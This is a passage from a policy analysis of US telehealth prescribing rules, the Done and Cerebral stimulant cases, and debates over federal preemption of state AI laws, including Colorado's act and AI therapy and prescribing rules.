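The argument was strong partly because lawmakers could accept it without deciding whether the looser rules were good. A senator who worried about online prescribing could still agree that nobody should lose a medicine overnight. In a December 2025 letter published by FORCE (2025), a group for people with hereditary cancer risks, organisations warned the DEA that clinicians were already booking appointments beyond the expiry date. Members of Congress had sent a similar letter that week, which Senator Warner's office (2025) released.

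The DEA then used the Medicare lapse as an example of a sudden cutoff. In its fourth extension, it cited an analysis that found video and telephone visits in traditional Medicare fell by 24 per cent in the first 17 days. That figure overstates the loss of care if some patients went to a clinic instead. The DEA also cited unpublished data from an interested party showing that about 7 million of 44.6 million controlled drug prescriptions in 2024 came from clinicians who had not first examined the patient in person. Even if the count is right, many of those patients could have made the one visit the act requires.

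Patients of online-only companies were in a harder position because their clinicians had no office to visit. They would have had to find another prescriber, and some would have failed. The fear was therefore realistic, but the companies' online-only model was one reason the cutoff would have been so severe.

The DEA could have protected existing patients without keeping the rules open for new ones. In May 2023 it tried a narrower solution, extending the emergency rules for six months and then giving patients who had started by that November another year with the same clinician. Five months later it abandoned that plan and extended the rules for everyone. Companies could keep enrolling patients, so each extension increased the number of people who would suffer if the next one failed. The DEA had reasons for the wider approach. People who had not yet found a clinician also needed care, and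 a rush for in-person appointments could have caused delays. But officials had to weigh those reasons against the risk of careless prescribing, and the risk of cutting off existing patients does not settle whether to let new ones enroll.

The final rule continues the emergency terms until 15 August 2027. Clinicians who apply for a registration by then may keep prescribing by video while the DEA considers their applications.

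### Who gains from short extensions

The lobbies say they want permanent rules, and for Medicare there is little reason to doubt it. Companies and hospitals find it hard to invest in a service that may lose its funding in three months. In August 2025, ATA Action asked for an extension of at least two years.

Congress has stronger reasons to keep extensions short. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what bills will cost, and the Alliance blames these estimates for the lack of a permanent law. Two more years of coverage have a lower estimated cost than ten. The dispute is over whether remote visits replace clinic visits, in which case Medicare pays about the same, or add to them. The Alliance points out that use has settled at about a quarter of Medicare patients a year. That should make the cost easier to predict, but it does not show how many of the visits are additional. A temporary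 law lets Congress put off the question and gives members who want tighter conditions another chance to ask for them.

With prescribing, the companies had more to gain from delay. The DEA brought two narrower permanent rules into force at the end of 2025, one on buprenorphine and one on veterans' care, but told clinicians they could continue under the emergency extension, which "imposes fewer requirements". Few clinicians had any reason to use the permanent rules during the extension. The telehealth lobbies' opposition to the 2025 registration proposal makes sense for the same reason, since their members would keep the looser requirements if the DEA withdrew the proposal and extended the emergency rules.

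Delay also suited the DEA. It issued the fourth extension without asking for public comments, saying that too little time remained before a deadline it had set itself 13 months earlier.

### What patient groups asked for

Patient groups and companies mostly asked Congress for the same things, but for different reasons. Both wanted Medicare to pay for telehealth visits at home and for telephone calls without video, known as audio-only visits. The PAN Foundation singled out audio-only visits when it joined the Alliance, because some patients have no other way to connect. A study that HealthLeaders cited early in the pandemic found that 41 per cent of Medicare patients had no computer with fast internet at home.

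ATA Action (2024) asked for audio-only coverage too. The Better Medicare Alliance, which represents private Medicare plans, wanted calls to count for "risk adjustment", the system that pays insurers more for sicker members. Insurers could then be paid for diagnoses that doctors record over the telephone, and patients might also gain.

The two sides differed more over what telehealth should replace. In November 2024 more than 50 patient and medical groups wrote to Congress to support home visits and audio-only coverage (NAMI, *Extending Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities*, 2024). They added that telehealth "is not a replacement for in-person care" and asked for a long-term strategy that covered quality as well as access. The Alliance's stated goal is for every provider to use telehealth at their own discretion and earn a consistent rate however they deliver care. Equal pay may help patients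 by keeping clinicians offering remote visits, but Medicare patients without extra insurance usually pay a fifth of the bill, so a higher rate costs them more.

Some patient groups had set out conditions early on. In 2020, 35 patient and consumer organisations published joint principles, available from the National Organization for Rare Disorders (NORD, 2020). They wanted the expansion of telehealth to continue safely after the emergency, and they called for more research on outcomes. They also asked insurers to explain clearly what they covered, and providers to use technology that complied with laws on privacy, disability access and civil rights, according to BioSpace's *Major Groups Representing Millions of Patients Release Telehealth Principles*. NORD and the ALS Association, which had endorsed the principles, became founding members of Patient Voices two years later. In the large letters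 that followed, the signatories asked for continued access but left out the conditions, partly because 450 organisations had to agree on a page of text.

The DEA had to press for most of the safeguards on controlled drugs itself. Some commenters on its 2025 proposal worried that clinicians were overprescribing stimulants, and criminal cases against online prescribers had heightened that concern. DEA official Cheri Oz said in announcing the fourth extension that the agency supported access "but not at the expense of public safety".

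The DEA dropped its plan for a nationwide check of patients' controlled drug prescriptions, which it judged impracticable. Under the final rule, clinicians must instead look up each patient in the prescription databases of the patient's state, the clinician's state, any state that shares data with either, and any other state where the clinician has reason to think the patient might fill the prescription. ATA Action calls that last requirement open-ended and wants to change it. It also plans to resist states that add their own restrictions. Pharmacies must start sending the DEA data on these prescriptions in January 2028, and clinicians in 2032, so the agency will have neither set of reports during the new system's first year.

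## What did looser telehealth rules do for patients, and what did they let through?

The looser telehealth rules have been in place for more than six years, long enough to compare the access argument with the results. Millions of patients used remote care, and the best evidence of a health benefit is for people addicted to opioids. The rules also let two online companies, Done and Cerebral, build businesses around stimulant prescriptions. A court sent Done's founder to prison, and Cerebral admitted to practices that had pushed its clinicians to prescribe.

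### Who used remote care

More than 28 million Medicare patients, about two in five, used telehealth in the first year of the pandemic, according to HHS OIG, the federal health department's inspector general. They used 88 times as many remote services as in the year before. Many of them were avoiding infection, so the later level, about a quarter of Medicare patients a year, is a better guide to lasting need. By then clinics were open, and people who still used telehealth either preferred it or had trouble travelling.

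Rural patients, who feature heavily in the lobbies' arguments, gained less than one might expect. In a companion report, the inspector general found that urban Medicare patients were more likely than rural ones to use telehealth that year. Poor broadband is one likely reason. Another is that Medicare's old rules already covered some rural areas, so lifting the location limits made the most difference to people in cities.

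Younger Medicare patients also used telehealth more than older ones. Since people under 65 generally qualify for Medicare through a disability, disabled people were probably heavy users. Almost a fifth of Medicare patients used certain audio-only services, and most of these patients had no other kind of remote visit. Older patients relied on audio-only services more than others did, which supports what the patient groups pressing for telephone coverage said about who needed it. It also fits the earlier finding that 41 per cent of Medicare patients had no computer with fast internet at home.

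Visit counts leave out people who tried to use telehealth and gave up. A deaf patient needs captions or an interpreter on the call, and a blind patient needs software that works with a screen reader. The FCC found that blind people often cannot read documents shared in video calls, and this presumably applies to medical calls too.

Remote visits fell 24 per cent nationally after Medicare coverage lapsed in October 2025. According to the DEA, they fell by close to 40 per cent or more in several states, including Florida, Louisiana and New York. Most visits still went ahead, partly because some clinicians kept providing them in the hope that Congress would pay them later.

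In *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth* (Backus, 2026), Las Vegas psychiatrist Sid Khurana said that without telehealth, one of his patients in rural Nevada might have to drive for six hours to continue treatment in person. He worried more that people already hesitant about mental health care would give up.

### The 7 million prescriptions

The DEA cited 7 million controlled drug prescriptions written in 2024 without a prior in-person examination. These made up about 16 per cent of controlled drug prescriptions at 258 organisations, whose data Epic, a medical records company, had reviewed with Johns Hopkins and Stanford. The National Law Review's *2026 Extension of Telemedicine Prescribing Flexibilities* (2026) presents the 16 per cent as a national share, but it covers only those organisations.

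The figure also counts prescriptions rather than patients. Someone who takes a stimulant every day may need a new prescription each month, so 7 million prescriptions could have gone to about 600,000 patients. The 258 organisations are probably mostly hospital systems and clinics that use Epic's software, so the data probably leave out most online-only companies, including the kind that prosecutors went after.

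The figure suggests that remote prescribing had become routine at established organisations. It cannot show how many of the patients could have visited a clinic once, or whether the diagnoses were sound.

### Did patients get better?

The strongest evidence comes from opioid addiction treatment. Buprenorphine reduces cravings and withdrawal, but patients who stop taking it are at high risk of overdose, so researchers track how long they stay on it.

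In *JAMA Psychiatry*, Christopher Jones and colleagues (2022) compared 105,240 Medicare patients who had opioid addiction before the pandemic with 70,538 who had it in the pandemic's first year. The share who had a telehealth visit for their addiction rose from 0.6 to 19.6 per cent. Within the pandemic group, patients with such visits had 27 per cent higher odds of staying on medication and 33 per cent lower odds of an overdose that needed medical treatment. In a follow-up study a year later, they found that the odds of a fatal overdose were also about a third lower for telehealth patients.

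These are large differences, but the studies were not randomized. Patients with a working phone, stable housing and a desire to recover are more likely to keep video appointments and less likely to overdose, and statistical adjustment can only partly correct for this. Some patients had also met their clinician in person. The studies are therefore good evidence for offering addiction treatment remotely, but weaker evidence that clinicians can safely skip the first in-person examination.

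Regulators had good reason to be most lenient with buprenorphine, because a patient who cannot get it may go back to fentanyl. Under a separate rule, a clinician who has checked the prescription database of the patient's state can start treatment by telephone and prescribe up to six months' supply, according to NABP, the association of pharmacy boards. The new permanent rule also keeps telephone treatment for opioid addiction (DEA, 2026).

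Randomised trials of remote mental health therapy began before the pandemic. Leonard Egede and colleagues (2015), in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, assigned 241 older veterans with depression to eight therapy sessions, either by videophone at home or in person. A year later, the two groups had done about equally well, which is encouraging for older people who find travel hard. But the veterans received a full course of therapy from trained staff, so the results don't apply to a half-hour call that ends in a stimulant prescription.

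### Done

Done Global, a California company, sold monthly subscriptions for ADHD treatment. In November 2025 a jury convicted its founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody, of distributing controlled substances, conspiring to distribute them, and conspiring to commit health care fraud. It also convicted He of conspiring to obstruct justice. The IRS, whose investigators worked on the case, reports in *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced* (2026) that on 7 July 2026 a judge sentenced He to six years in prison and Brody to two, and fined each of them $1 million.

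Prosecutors showed that Done's scheme had put more than 37 million Adderall pills into circulation. The company limited first visits to half the length of a typical examination and pressed clinicians to diagnose ADHD. After that, an "auto-refill" feature generated a message saying the patient wanted more pills, and a clinician signed the prescription. Some patients went years without seeing a clinician. Clinicians kept authorising pills for people in involuntary psychiatric care and for some who had died.

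Brody alone prescribed 394,324 stimulant pills to 6,559 people he had never evaluated, an average of 60 each. Three mothers testified that Done had ignored their warnings to stop prescribing to their children.

If a typical Done prescription was 60 pills, the scheme's 37 million pills would be about 620,000 prescriptions. The 258 organisations in the DEA's figures wrote more than ten times as many remote prescriptions in 2024 alone. So Done was a small part of remote prescribing, though it did a very large amount of harm for one company. Prosecutors have also indicted the company itself and its medical practice, according to the IRS's *Digital health company and medical practice indicted in $100m Adderall distribution scheme*.

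### Cerebral

Cerebral, a larger online mental health company, avoided prosecution by signing an agreement with federal prosecutors in Brooklyn in November 2024 (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024). It admitted a list of facts, accepted that they amounted to potential violations of drug law, and forfeited $3.65 million. Prosecutors deferred a $2.92 million fine because Cerebral could not pay, and agreed to waive it later unless the company's finances changed. Cerebral had dismissed its chief executive in May 2022, stopped prescribing controlled drugs that October, and promised not to start again.

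According to a U.S. Department of Justice press release, it also settled a separate federal civil case about patients' data and its cancellation practices. The settlement included about $5 million in redress and a $10 million penalty, with all but $2 million of the penalty suspended.

The admitted facts include the company's internal targets. From May 2021, the chief executive wanted 95 per cent of first visits on its medication plans to end in a prescription, whatever the patient's condition. Managers knew that the number had no basis in medical research. They coached clinicians with low rates, threatened some with disciplinary marks and offered bonuses to supervisors. Even so, the rate fell from about 95 per cent in January 2021 to 83 per cent in December. Some clinicians objected openly to the pressure, and others apparently kept using their own judgement.

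A second campaign, aimed at ADHD, worked better. Cerebral emailed more than 500 clinicians about patients who had ADHD and no other condition but were not taking a stimulant. Managers calculated that 240 of the 800 patients flagged in one month got medication they would not otherwise have received.

Some of those 240 may have benefited. Stimulants are the usual first treatment for adults with ADHD alone, and the chief executive defended the campaign on that ground. But Cerebral had not consulted its clinical advisory board, and clinicians had already told managers they doubted that some patients had ADHD.

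### How the subscription model pushed prescribing up

An online clinic pays for advertising before it earns anything from a patient, and it recovers the cost only if the patient keeps paying. The online clinic Done spent more than $40 million on social media advertisements. A patient who learns at the first visit that she does not have ADHD has little reason to stay subscribed, but one who is prescribed a stimulant has to keep coming back for new prescriptions because federal law does not allow refills of Schedule II drugs.

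In October 2021, managers at the telehealth company Cerebral found that patients taking a controlled drug were about 5 to 8 per cent more likely to stay with the company than those taking another ADHD medicine. The chief executive called the difference "very significant", and the company began to track how many ADHD patients were on stimulants.

Short appointments put the same pressure on clinicians. Cerebral scheduled 30 minutes for a first visit and generally paid clinicians $35 to $45 per visit. At $40, a clinician who kept to the schedule earned $80 an hour, but only $40 if a doubtful case took the full hour. Refusing a prescription also tends to take longer than writing one, since a disappointed patient wants an explanation. Cerebral clinicians reported that some patients became very angry when they did not get a stimulant.

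Both companies also tied pay more directly to prescriptions. When a patient's usual clinician was away, Cerebral paid a substitute nurse $10 for an ordinary prescription and $25 for a controlled-substance prescription. Done paid some clinicians up to $60,000 a month to sign Adderall prescriptions every 30 seconds, and fired or refused to hire clinicians who would not take part.

An in-person clinic could pay its staff in the same way, but the emergency rules let a company enrol patients nationwide without opening an office, which allowed a bad incentive to spread quickly. Supporters of the looser rules can fairly reply that the rules never permitted what Done did. A remote prescription still had to serve a legitimate medical purpose and follow a live, two-way conversation with the patient. The rule against Done's refills existed from the beginning, but the government took years to enforce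 it.

### What the inspector general found in Medicare

The inspector general's staff examined about 742,000 clinicians and other providers who billed Medicare for telehealth in the first year of the pandemic. Using seven measures of suspicious billing, they flagged only 1,714, or about 0.2 per cent, who had received $127.7 million in total.

The true share of problem providers could be higher or lower. The staff set very high thresholds, so they would have missed anyone who overbilled moderately, but they also did not confirm fraud by any of the 1,714. More than half of those flagged worked in a practice with another flagged provider, so some practices may have encouraged the billing. Only 41 appeared to be linked to telehealth companies, though Medicare had no systematic way to identify them. The inspector general recommended that Medicare's administrators start doing so, but the administrators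 did not say clearly whether they agreed.

Other audits point the same way:

- For ordinary remote consultations, providers followed the rules in 105 of 110 sampled cases, and Medicare had paid just $446 for the other five, according to AONL (2024), a body for nurse leaders.
- For psychotherapy, the inspector general estimated that $580 million of the $1 billion Medicare paid in the first pandemic year was improper, as HealthLeaders reported. The error rate was 61 per cent for remote sessions and 57 per cent for those in person, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *$580M in psychotherapy improperly billed to Medicare in 2020, HHS says*.
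- For brief virtual check-ins and online messages from 2019 to 2022, about $2.26 million of roughly $24 million may have been improper, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *CMS may have improperly paid $2.26M for virtual Medicare services*.

The psychotherapy figure has little to do with telehealth, though it sounds alarming. The two samples covered only 111 and 105 days of treatment, so the four-percentage-point gap between them could easily be chance. Most of the errors were missing signatures or missing records of session length, and an unsigned note does not mean the patient went untreated.

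These audits would not have caught Done or Cerebral early, because both companies made their money mainly from subscriptions that patients paid for themselves. Done's conspirators did defraud Medicare and other insurers of about $12.3 million, but they did it by making false statements to get the pills covered at pharmacies. A clean record on Medicare visits is reassuring about most clinicians, but it is weak evidence about companies that work outside Medicare.

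### Which safeguards would have stopped them?

The DEA's 2025 proposal contained most of the suggested safeguards, and the final rule kept some of them. The table compares them with the old in-person examination requirement.

| Safeguard | In the final rule? | Effect on Done and Cerebral | Cost to ordinary patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination in person first | Not for registered clinicians | Would have blocked both | High for people far from a clinic |
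| Under half of Schedule II prescriptions remote | No | Would have blocked clinicians who worked only online | High for patients of video-only psychiatrists |
| Clinician in the patient's state for Schedule II | No | Small; a company can hire in each state | High where psychiatrists are scarce |
| Registration of clinicians | Yes | Some | Low, if enough clinicians apply |
| Registration of companies | No | Probably large | Low, unless small companies close |
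| Prescription database checks | Yes, in some states | Some at Cerebral, little at Done | Low |
| Schedule II limited to certain specialties | Yes | Small | High for patients who rely on a family doctor |

The measures most certain to stop Done would also have cut off Khurana's patient in rural Nevada. The limit by specialty might not have stopped Done or Cerebral, because both were mental health companies and psychiatry is on the permitted list. Kuntz explains that nurse practitioners and physician assistants can also qualify with a certificate in the specialty or, without one, through an agreement with a registered physician. A company determined to prescribe could arrange such agreements.

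Prescription database checks gave limited protection at Cerebral. They can reveal a patient who is getting the same drug from several clinicians, and Cerebral had more than 2,000 duplicate accounts. At least one patient got stimulants from several of the company's clinicians after staff had flagged the patient for misusing them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Telehealth Company Cerebral Agrees to Pay Over $3.6 Million*. Cerebral paid clinicians $10 for each required check, but until May 2022 it paid only for checks on patients with ADHD. Its managers recognised that this could encourage clinicians to diagnose the condition. Checks also can't identify patients who get a drug they don't need from a single supplier, which was the main problem at Done.

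The 2025 proposal would have made clinicians confirm each patient's identity on screen and keep a picture of the patient's photo ID, according to JD Supra. That could have caught many of the duplicate accounts with little burden on honest patients. Clinicians will have to start storing identity records in patients' charts in January 2028, according to ATA Action.

Requiring telehealth companies to register with the DEA was the part of the proposal that most directly addressed the cause of the problem. Executives set the targets and the pay at both companies, and a company that loses one registered clinician can hire another. Done's executives might well have lied on an application, as they lied to pharmacies. But the DEA could have suspended the company's registration without waiting for a criminal trial, which ended about three years after national pharmacy chains began to block Done's prescriptions.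 Company registration would also have burdened ordinary patients less than almost anything else in the proposal. The DEA has dropped the requirement only "at this time", so it could still bring it back.

A ban on paying clinicians by the prescription would be simpler still, and it is hard to see which honest patient it would hurt.

A compromise on examinations is also possible. *Continuity of Care via Telemedicine for Veterans Affairs Patients* (Federal Register, 2025) lets clinicians in the veterans' health system prescribe remotely once any one of them has examined the patient, provided that they review the patient's shared record and the state database. A wider version could accept an examination by the patient's own family doctor. The remote clinician might then see a diagnosis of bipolar disorder before prescribing a stimulant. Outside the veterans' system, though, patients' records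 are scattered, and people with no regular doctor would still lack a qualifying examination.

Screening for clinicians with unusually high prescription totals might have been the fastest check, and it leaves everyone else alone. A clinician with Brody's volume should stand out in the reports that pharmacies must send the DEA from 2028, much as the 1,714 providers stood out in Medicare's data.

Until then, much depends on pharmacists, who noticed the problems at Done before the courts did. ATA Action asked the DEA to specify which warning signs should make pharmacists hesitate over a telehealth prescription, but the DEA declined. Cautious pharmacists may therefore turn away patients with sound prescriptions as well as those with bad ones.

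## How are these arguments used for and against AI laws?

Robotaxi and telehealth companies found allies among people who wanted to use their products. AI companies have found fewer, because many of the laws they want to loosen cover systems that employers, insurers or government agencies use to make decisions about other people. A job applicant does not choose the software that screens her and may not know it exists. Disability organisations have mostly asked for stricter rules on such systems and have opposed federal proposals to stop states from writing those rules.

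### The 2025 moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House passed H.R. 1, President Trump's tax and spending bill, with a clause that barred states and cities from enforcing AI laws for ten years. It covered any law "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. As Hung (2026) points out, this went much further than making the rules uniform. Preemption often replaces state rules with a federal rule, or overrides only the state rules that conflict with federal law. Congress had passed no general AI law, so the clause would have blocked the states' rules without replacing them.

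The Senate Commerce Committee then rewrote the clause so that states would have to choose between regulating AI and receiving federal broadband money. In the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *The Leadership Conference Letter With 50+ Signatures to U.S. Senate*, more than 50 organisations, including AAPD and the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, urged senators to remove the clause. They warned that "automated decision systems" could mean almost anything a computer does, so the clause might also block general civil rights and consumer laws. Their examples of harm included software that had cut disabled people off from public benefits.

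Disability groups had bigger worries about H.R. 1 than its clause restricting state AI laws. AAPD raised the clause in a statement that was mostly about Medicaid cuts. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause after states had complained. Because the vote was nearly unanimous, it is hard to tell which objection mattered.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters tried again that autumn to pass a pause on state AI rules, this time through the annual defence bill, which Congress rarely fails to pass. According to S&P Global (2025), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body whose members include Amazon and Google, estimated that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. Any such estimate depends on a guess about what the fifty state legislatures would otherwise do.

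More than 200 organisations signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), including DREDF, the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, unions, consumer groups and parents' groups. Attorneys general of both parties, from 35 states and the District of Columbia, also asked Congress not to override state AI laws (Insurance Journal, 2025). On 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the preemption clause, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

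President Trump then signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose funding from a $42.45 billion programme that extends broadband to places without it.

Disability groups responded with their own access argument. DREDF (2025) warned that withholding the money would slow high-speed internet in rural places, where disabled people need it for telehealth, work and contact with others. AAPD (2025) agreed, and added that it "strongly supports" a federal framework that would make AI comply with civil rights law. It objected to losing the states' protections before Congress had written any.

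### The case for one national rule

Forty-three organisations set out the public interest case for preemption in Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter to Congress dated 28 January. They asked for a temporary ban on certain state AI laws while Congress wrote a national framework. They argued that differing state rules raise companies' costs and therefore consumer prices, and that startups suffer most because they cannot absorb those costs as large firms can. They also warned that a few states could set the rules for the whole country, and that the United States would fall behind its competitors.

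The argument that differing state laws burden small firms most is sound. If complying with one state's law costs $50,000 and ten states pass different laws, a startup with $5 million in revenue would spend a tenth of it on compliance, while the cost would be negligible for Google. But lawmakers can also solve this problem by exempting small firms. Colorado's 2024 AI act excused many businesses with fewer than 50 employees from several of its duties.

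The signatories also wrote that existing laws would continue to apply to AI, but the groups that objected to the defence bill argued that regulators often cannot enforce even general discrimination law without a rule that lets them see how a system works. A landlord who turns down a tenant because of her disability breaks the law whether or not he uses software. But if the software gives him only a score, he and the tenant may not know that her disability lowered it.

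Trade bodies such as NetChoice and the Consumer Technology Association signed the letter alongside many free-market think tanks. Other signatories had names suggesting that they speak for members of the public, including the American Association of Senior Citizens, Concerned Veterans for America and Stop Child Predators. No disability organisation signed, and the letter did not mention disabled people or accessibility. Two weeks earlier, three disability groups had joined the Consumer Technology Association in a letter supporting the draft bill on self-driving cars, which their members might be able to use.

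The signatories did not name the state laws they wanted to block or say how long the ban should last, so nobody can compare their request with a later bill.

### The House bills of 2026

In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that included preemption and called on Congress to pass it by the end of the year, according to the law firm Proskauer. Two months later, news broke that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had helped defeat the moratorium, was negotiating a bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) and 46 other organisations urged her to "reject any deal that would preempt state AI laws". AAPD signed, as did organisations of bereaved parents and AI safety groups such as Encode AI.

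A draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. States could probably still have regulated how employers use hiring software, but perhaps could not have required developers to test it for bias. More than 130 groups opposed the draft, according to Demand Progress' *130 Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026), as did 203 legislators from 42 states, according to State Sen. Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). In Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026), a lawyer for the consumer group complained that the draft did nothing about discrimination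 in jobs and housing, consumer fraud or AI companions.

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the text and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would require only the largest developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. States could no longer set their own rules on transparency, auditing and reporting for catastrophic risk, but the ban does not appear to cover state laws on hiring software.

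The sponsors repeated the public interest arguments from January. In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), they said the bill would avoid a patchwork of state rules, keep the country competitive and spare small innovators red tape. This time the bill partly supported the argument, because it does not regulate small firms.

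Some critics changed their position after the bill was revised. Public Knowledge, a technology policy group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the revised bill, according to a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan on Capitol Releases. In Trahan's *What They're Saying*, which also lists AI policy researchers and companies' critics as supporters, Encode AI's general counsel called the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft but said that important issues remained. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, pointed out a drawback of the revision, which is that the FRONTIER Act's narrower ban on state laws has no end date, while the June ban would have lasted three years.

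Trahan's list contains no disability group. A week before the sponsors introduced the bill, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) and about 30 other organisations, including the National Disability Rights Network, wrote to House Democrats. They also asked for independent audits, but to look for discrimination in hiring, housing, health care and public benefits. They wanted people to have a right to sue, and they opposed preemption of any kind. The FRONTIER Act's audits concern catastrophic risk, so they would not check whether a hiring test treated a disabled applicant fairly.

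In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate Senate bill that would also override state laws. It would require developers to guard against catastrophic harm and let the government block unsafe models. Some supporters of preemption consider it essential to any federal law. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute about Senator Cantwell's proposed framework, argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework could benefit consumers, but only if it replaced a "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" patchwork of state laws.

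### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 act was the first broad state law on private companies' use of AI, and disability groups defended it in the state and in Congress. It applied to "high-risk" systems that influence important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, education and health care. Companies that used these systems would have had to assess their effects and tell people about them. People could correct wrong data and appeal a bad decision. The notices had to be in plain language and in a format accessible to disabled people, according to Vote Smart's *SB 24-205*.

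BSA, the software industry's trade body, told the state Senate committee that AI benefits businesses of every size and their customers. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, warned in *Colorado's Landmark AI Legislation Would Create Significant Compliance Burden* that appeals could "overwhelm an employer's entire hiring process" and stifle the use of AI.

Reviewing appeals would add work for employers. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and the software rejects 900 of them. If a tenth of those appeal and each review takes 15 minutes, a recruiter needs 22.5 hours to review the appeals. Reading all 1,000 applications by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 83 hours, so the employer would still save time.

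Littler's warning is also an access argument on behalf of employers, who would lose a useful tool. Applicants would lose something only if the software treated them better than a recruiter does. That may sometimes be true, because recruiters have prejudices too, but the company would have to test the software to know.

According to Public Interest Coalition's *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205)*, AAPD and 12 other organisations wanted to keep the act's broad definition of covered systems, its direct notices and its impact assessments. The American Foundation for the Blind's survey of AI users supports their concern about hiring. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reports that 42 per cent of the job seekers surveyed had faced an automated test or interview, and that disabled applicants had trouble with them more often than other applicants. Some tests made people turn off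 the assistive technology on their computers, and others judged them by neurotypical standards. Advance notice helps because applicants can ask for another format only if they know what is coming.

The clearest example of harm comes from public benefits. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people should get. The algorithm sharply cut many people's hours and mishandled conditions such as cerebral palsy. Patients learned why their hours had been cut only after legal aid lawyers sued. One of those lawyers, Kevin De Liban, later founded TechTonic Justice, which signed the November 2025 and May 2026 letters against preemption.

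Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado act with reservations and asked legislators to "significantly improve" it, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect. Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

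The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" an important decision. *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, from the law firm Constangy, explains that the law concentrates on notice, record-keeping and human review and drops the broader system for managing risk. The coalition therefore kept its notice requirements but lost much of the rest. Some form of human review also survived, although Littler had said that reviewing decisions could swamp employers. Legislators mainly removed the duty to look for problems in advance.

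This matters especially for disabled people. A rejected applicant can appeal her own case, but she cannot see a pattern across thousands of applicants. Disabilities vary so much that the pattern may be hard to find even with the data, and a company with no duty to look for it may not find it. The new law is more permissive than the 2024 act, but it still gives Coloradans rights over automated decisions that people in most states lack.

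### AI therapy and AI prescribing

The access argument is stronger in health care, because the alternative to AI may be no care. More than 120 million Americans live in areas that the federal government classifies as short of mental health professionals, while a chatbot is cheap and available at any hour.

In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional provides it. Therapists may still use AI for notes, scheduling and billing, but not to make treatment decisions. The state can fine violators up to $10,000. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers backed the law. Its members have a professional interest in limiting therapy to licensed people, and they also know firsthand what can go wrong in it.

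About 8 per cent of the people in the foundation's survey had used AI for therapy or mental health support. Everyone surveyed already used AI, so the share of the whole population is probably lower. Silverman and colleagues report that those who had used it this way liked its constant availability and anonymity, but complained of "canned" replies and thought some responses could harm people with more complex conditions.

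Illinois bars companies from selling chatbot conversations as therapy, but people can still tell a general chatbot about their depression. Patients therefore lose less than the companies' argument implies, though the law may push them towards products that weren't designed for therapy. Utah's law from the same year allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, restricts advertising in them and bars companies from selling users' health data.

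Utah also went further on prescribing in January 2026, when it started a pilot in which Doctronic, a health technology company, uses AI to renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. At launch, the pilot covered about 190 common medicines and excluded controlled drugs. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI worked alone.

Those limits would have ruled out Done's automatic Adderall refills, but one of the old incentives remains. Patients paid Doctronic $4 for each renewal, so the company earns more when it approves more of them, although $4 is a small incentive.

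The access argument also only partly supports the pilot, because people who have never had a clinician have no prescription to renew. The pilot mainly helps patients who have a diagnosis but cannot get an appointment before their pills run out, which is a common and sometimes dangerous problem. A federal bill, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would reach people without a clinician by letting an AI system prescribe if a state authorised it and the FDA had cleared or approved it. The Utah pilot does not yet provide the evidence to justify that step, since renewing a drug is much easier than choosing one.

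Disability groups have focused on a different use of medical AI, insurers' decisions about whether to pay for care. DREDF praised states that require a human doctor to make the final decision. The survey found that disabled respondents were almost three times as likely as others to report being refused a treatment or medicine in the past two years. The survey does not show how many refusals involved AI, and disabled people ask for more care, so they would be refused more often under any system.

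Training data is another concern. The National Council on Disability, a federal agency, referred senators in its *Statement for the Record* (2026) to its earlier report on how clinical trials exclude disabled people. A model trained on data from those trials may be less reliable for disabled people, so the patients who most need easier access could get the least accurate advice.

### Image description and privacy law

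Some rules block tools that disabled people want. Silverman and colleagues found that 44 per cent of disabled respondents used AI to describe images or surroundings, compared with 26 per cent of other respondents. A blind person can use such a tool to read a letter, find a door or learn who is in the room.

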